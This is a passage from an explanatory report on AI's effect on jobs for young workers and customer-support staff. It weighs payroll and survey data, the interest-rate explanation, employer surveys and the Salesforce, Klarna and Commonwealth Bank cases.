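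A harder problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP records, but by only 2.2 points, which may be due to chance, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points) and differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference.

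The ADP firms are also larger than average, and all of them survived the whole period. The sample can therefore lose support jobs when a firm hands its help desk to a contractor, even though people still do those jobs elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that check would still miss jobs moved to a contractor that doesn't use ADP or is based abroad.

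Young people in office jobs exposed to automation have probably fallen behind, though the size of the effect across the whole economy is uncertain.

### Interest rates or AI?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that an ordinary economic slowdown caused the effects that the earlier version of the study attributed to AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but others can check the data behind their argument.

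Their main argument is that much of the decline happened too early for AI to explain it. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of it had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. For AI to have caused that early decline, firms would have had to decide within those months that it could replace junior staff, connect it to their systems, make it secure and change their hiring. OpenAI didn't launch its business version of ChatGPT until August 2023. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses in a Census Bureau survey even planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services.

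Job advertisements also began falling too early for ChatGPT to have caused the initial drop. Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed more than 238 million US job postings and found that postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms invest and hire less. Many of the exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to rate rises.

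They also explain why a general hiring freeze would seem to single out the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The next group stays the same size, because the new 26-year-olds replace the oldest members who leave it. The statistics then show a sharp fall in jobs for the young, although employers treated all ages alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel, which supports this explanation.

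Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but hardly uses AI. The gap between more and less exposed young workers also appeared both in occupations that are sensitive to interest rates and in those that are not. Their measure of sensitivity may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work, because it comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods.

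They conceded that other causes explain at least part of the decline for exposed young workers before 2024. When they compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a firm cutting all its hiring, the decline became clear only in 2024.

The August revision strengthens their case that higher interest rates alone don't explain the decline. Exposed occupations had grown unusually fast during the pandemic, so some later decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they had returned to about their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen about another 17 points. If the only cause were higher rates or the end of a pandemic boom, the gap should have stopped growing by now, but it has kept widening for more than three years, including after rates began to fall. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement,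 but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the comparison within firms became more sensitive to their choices after they improved their data.

AI does not explain the decline in customer service jobs up to mid-2023 well, but it is a plausible cause of part of the decline since 2024, when firms began using answering systems based on language models on a large scale. Nobody has yet measured, for support workers alone, how much of the recent decline is due to AI and how much to other causes.

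### What employers report

In the Gartner survey of 275 service leaders mentioned earlier, 21% said that their organisations had reduced the number of support workers because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over 18 months.

If all 275 organisations were the same size, the total reduction would be

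$$0.21\times 16.7\%\approx 3.5\%$$

over a year and a half, or a little over 2% a year. Larger firms may have cut more or less than smaller ones, so this is only a rough estimate. It is still well above the half a percent a year in the official projection for customer service, and below the 4.8% fall in the US employer survey. The comparison also leaves out firms that never hired the people they would otherwise have needed.

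Freezing hiring was much more common than dismissing people.

| What organisations were doing | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Moving support workers to other roles within service | 71% |
| Freezing hiring | 45% |
| Moving support workers to other parts of the business | 39% |
| Forcing staff reductions | 20% |
| Rehiring after earlier cuts | 7% |
| Planning to rehire within 18 months | 11% |

This matches the payroll records, in which employment fell among young people because firms hired fewer of them. More than half of the leaders had also hired specialists to support their AI projects, though a former support worker might not qualify for those jobs.

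If all the organisations that rehired were among the 21% that cut staff because of AI, a third of that group have already reversed at least part of the cut. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, blames managers who cut staff based on what they expect AI to do rather than what it has done. The remaining workers then can't handle the requests that the system fails to close, and the firm has to recruit and train people again. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027.

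Gartner sells advice, so it has a commercial interest in warning firms against cutting jobs too fast, and some leaders may not want to admit to dismissals. Forrester, another advisory firm, is gloomier. Its *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* forecasts that postings for customer service jobs, which were already declining, will fall further. The two firms' views are compatible, because a company can stop advertising jobs without dismissing anyone.

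### Three companies that changed their support staff

Individual companies attract more attention than surveys, but their announcements are often poor evidence, and some looked different a few months later.

Salesforce reported one of the largest reductions. In a 2025 podcast, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had gone from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people with its AI system. The company added that it had moved hundreds of support staff into sales, professional services and other work, and that it no longer needed to fill vacant support engineer jobs. It did not publicly account for all 4,000 positions, so it is unclear how many people lost their jobs. Salesforce also sells the AI system, which gives it a reason to present the reduction as a success for AI.

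Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its answering system was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. This was an estimate of capacity, not a count of dismissals, and outside contractors handled much of the company's support. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, and that it was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person.

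Klarna kept its AI system but decided that it needed some more people alongside it, although people often describe this as the company giving up on AI. Later in 2025, Klarna raised its estimate of how much work the system does to that of 853 full-time staff.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice system, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the workers, replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts completely, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether it needed the jobs.

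The number of jobs was tiny for a bank of that size, but the case shows what to check in others. If automation has replaced workers, fewer requests should reach people before the cut, and waiting times should not rise after it. The bank's workers could see the queue and had a union to dispute the claim. At a company where neither is true, outsiders may never learn whether the system was handling the requests.

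### Outsourcing countries

US job statistics leave out many of the people who support American customers. Most of the workers in the software company's experiment were in the Philippines. If a similar firm replaced such workers with an answering system, the job losses would not appear in those statistics or in the ADP records.

Total outsourcing employment in the Philippines rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 1.82 million in 2024, according to IBPAP, the industry's trade association. India's technology association, Nasscom, estimated that the country's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, some 126,000 more than a year earlier.

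These totals are too broad to show whether automation has reduced the number of support jobs. The Philippine figure includes accounting, health care administration and software work as well as call centres, and most of the Indian workers are not in support, so growth in either total could hide a decline in first-line jobs. Both figures come from associations that promote their industries, and both predate the current models.

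Language models could raise or lower employment in these countries. An answering system competes with outsourced first-line work, which is often standard and well documented. But an assistant can make foreign workers more useful to American customers, partly by improving their English. Firms might then move more jobs abroad, and the US would lose support jobs partly because of AI, even though people still did the work.

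Wages also affect which jobs firms automate first, because automation saves less, or even loses money, where wages are low. A firm with support staff in both the United States and the Philippines might therefore automate the American jobs first, unless the Philippine staff handle the easier requests.

### Why higher productivity need not mean fewer jobs

Suppose a support centre has 1,000 workers, and an assistant lets each of them solve 15% more problems per hour, as at the software company. If the number of requests stays the same, the centre needs

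$$\frac{1{,}000}{1.15}\approx 870$$

workers, or 130 fewer. That is a 13% reduction, not 15%. Whether 130 people lose their jobs depends on several other things.

The most important factor is how many people leave anyway. At a yearly turnover of 60%, the industry estimate mentioned earlier, about 50 of the 1,000 workers leave each month. The centre could shrink to 870 workers in less than three months by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. At a help desk where only 6% leave each year, the same reduction would take more than two years, so a manager in a hurry would be more likely to dismiss people.

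In its previous edition of projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of computer support specialists, including those who maintain networks, to fall by 24,200 over ten years, or about 2,400 a year. It also expected about 50,500 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Employers could therefore make the whole projected cut through turnover alone, by leaving roughly one vacancy in twenty unfilled.

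Hiring fewer people instead of laying staff off protects those who already have jobs at the expense of those who want one. A 23-year-old who would have started on a help desk sees only fewer job advertisements and may not know that automation affected them. Layoff counts also leave that person out, so a low count is weak evidence that automation has had little effect.

The number of requests may change too. If faster service or a growing customer base brings in 15% more, the centre in the example needs all 1,000 workers again. And when an answering system handles the easy requests, the remaining ones take longer, as they did at T-Tech.

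Some support workers move to other jobs at the same firm. When one moves to sales, the number of support jobs falls although nobody becomes unemployed. A worker who goes from answering tickets to editing the knowledge base may still count as a support worker. A firm can cite these moves to describe its cuts as painless, so the useful figure is how many affected workers were still employed there a year later, and at what pay.

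Firms may also credit AI with cuts they made for other reasons. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, lost customers or moved its call centre abroad can tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, which sounds better than admitting to a mistake or weak sales. Announcements can also understate the effect of automation, since some firms leave jobs unfilled because of AI without saying so.

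Payroll records don't depend on what firms choose to announce, but they don't show why a firm hired fewer people. A stronger test would compare similar support centres that introduced an answering system at different times, and count hires, dismissals, requests and work sent to contractors at each. Researchers can't do this with the ADP data because the firms are anonymous and can't be matched to the software they use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states as the closest substitute. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in those that use it least. But states that adopt AI early differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have and how much those firms hired during the pandemic.
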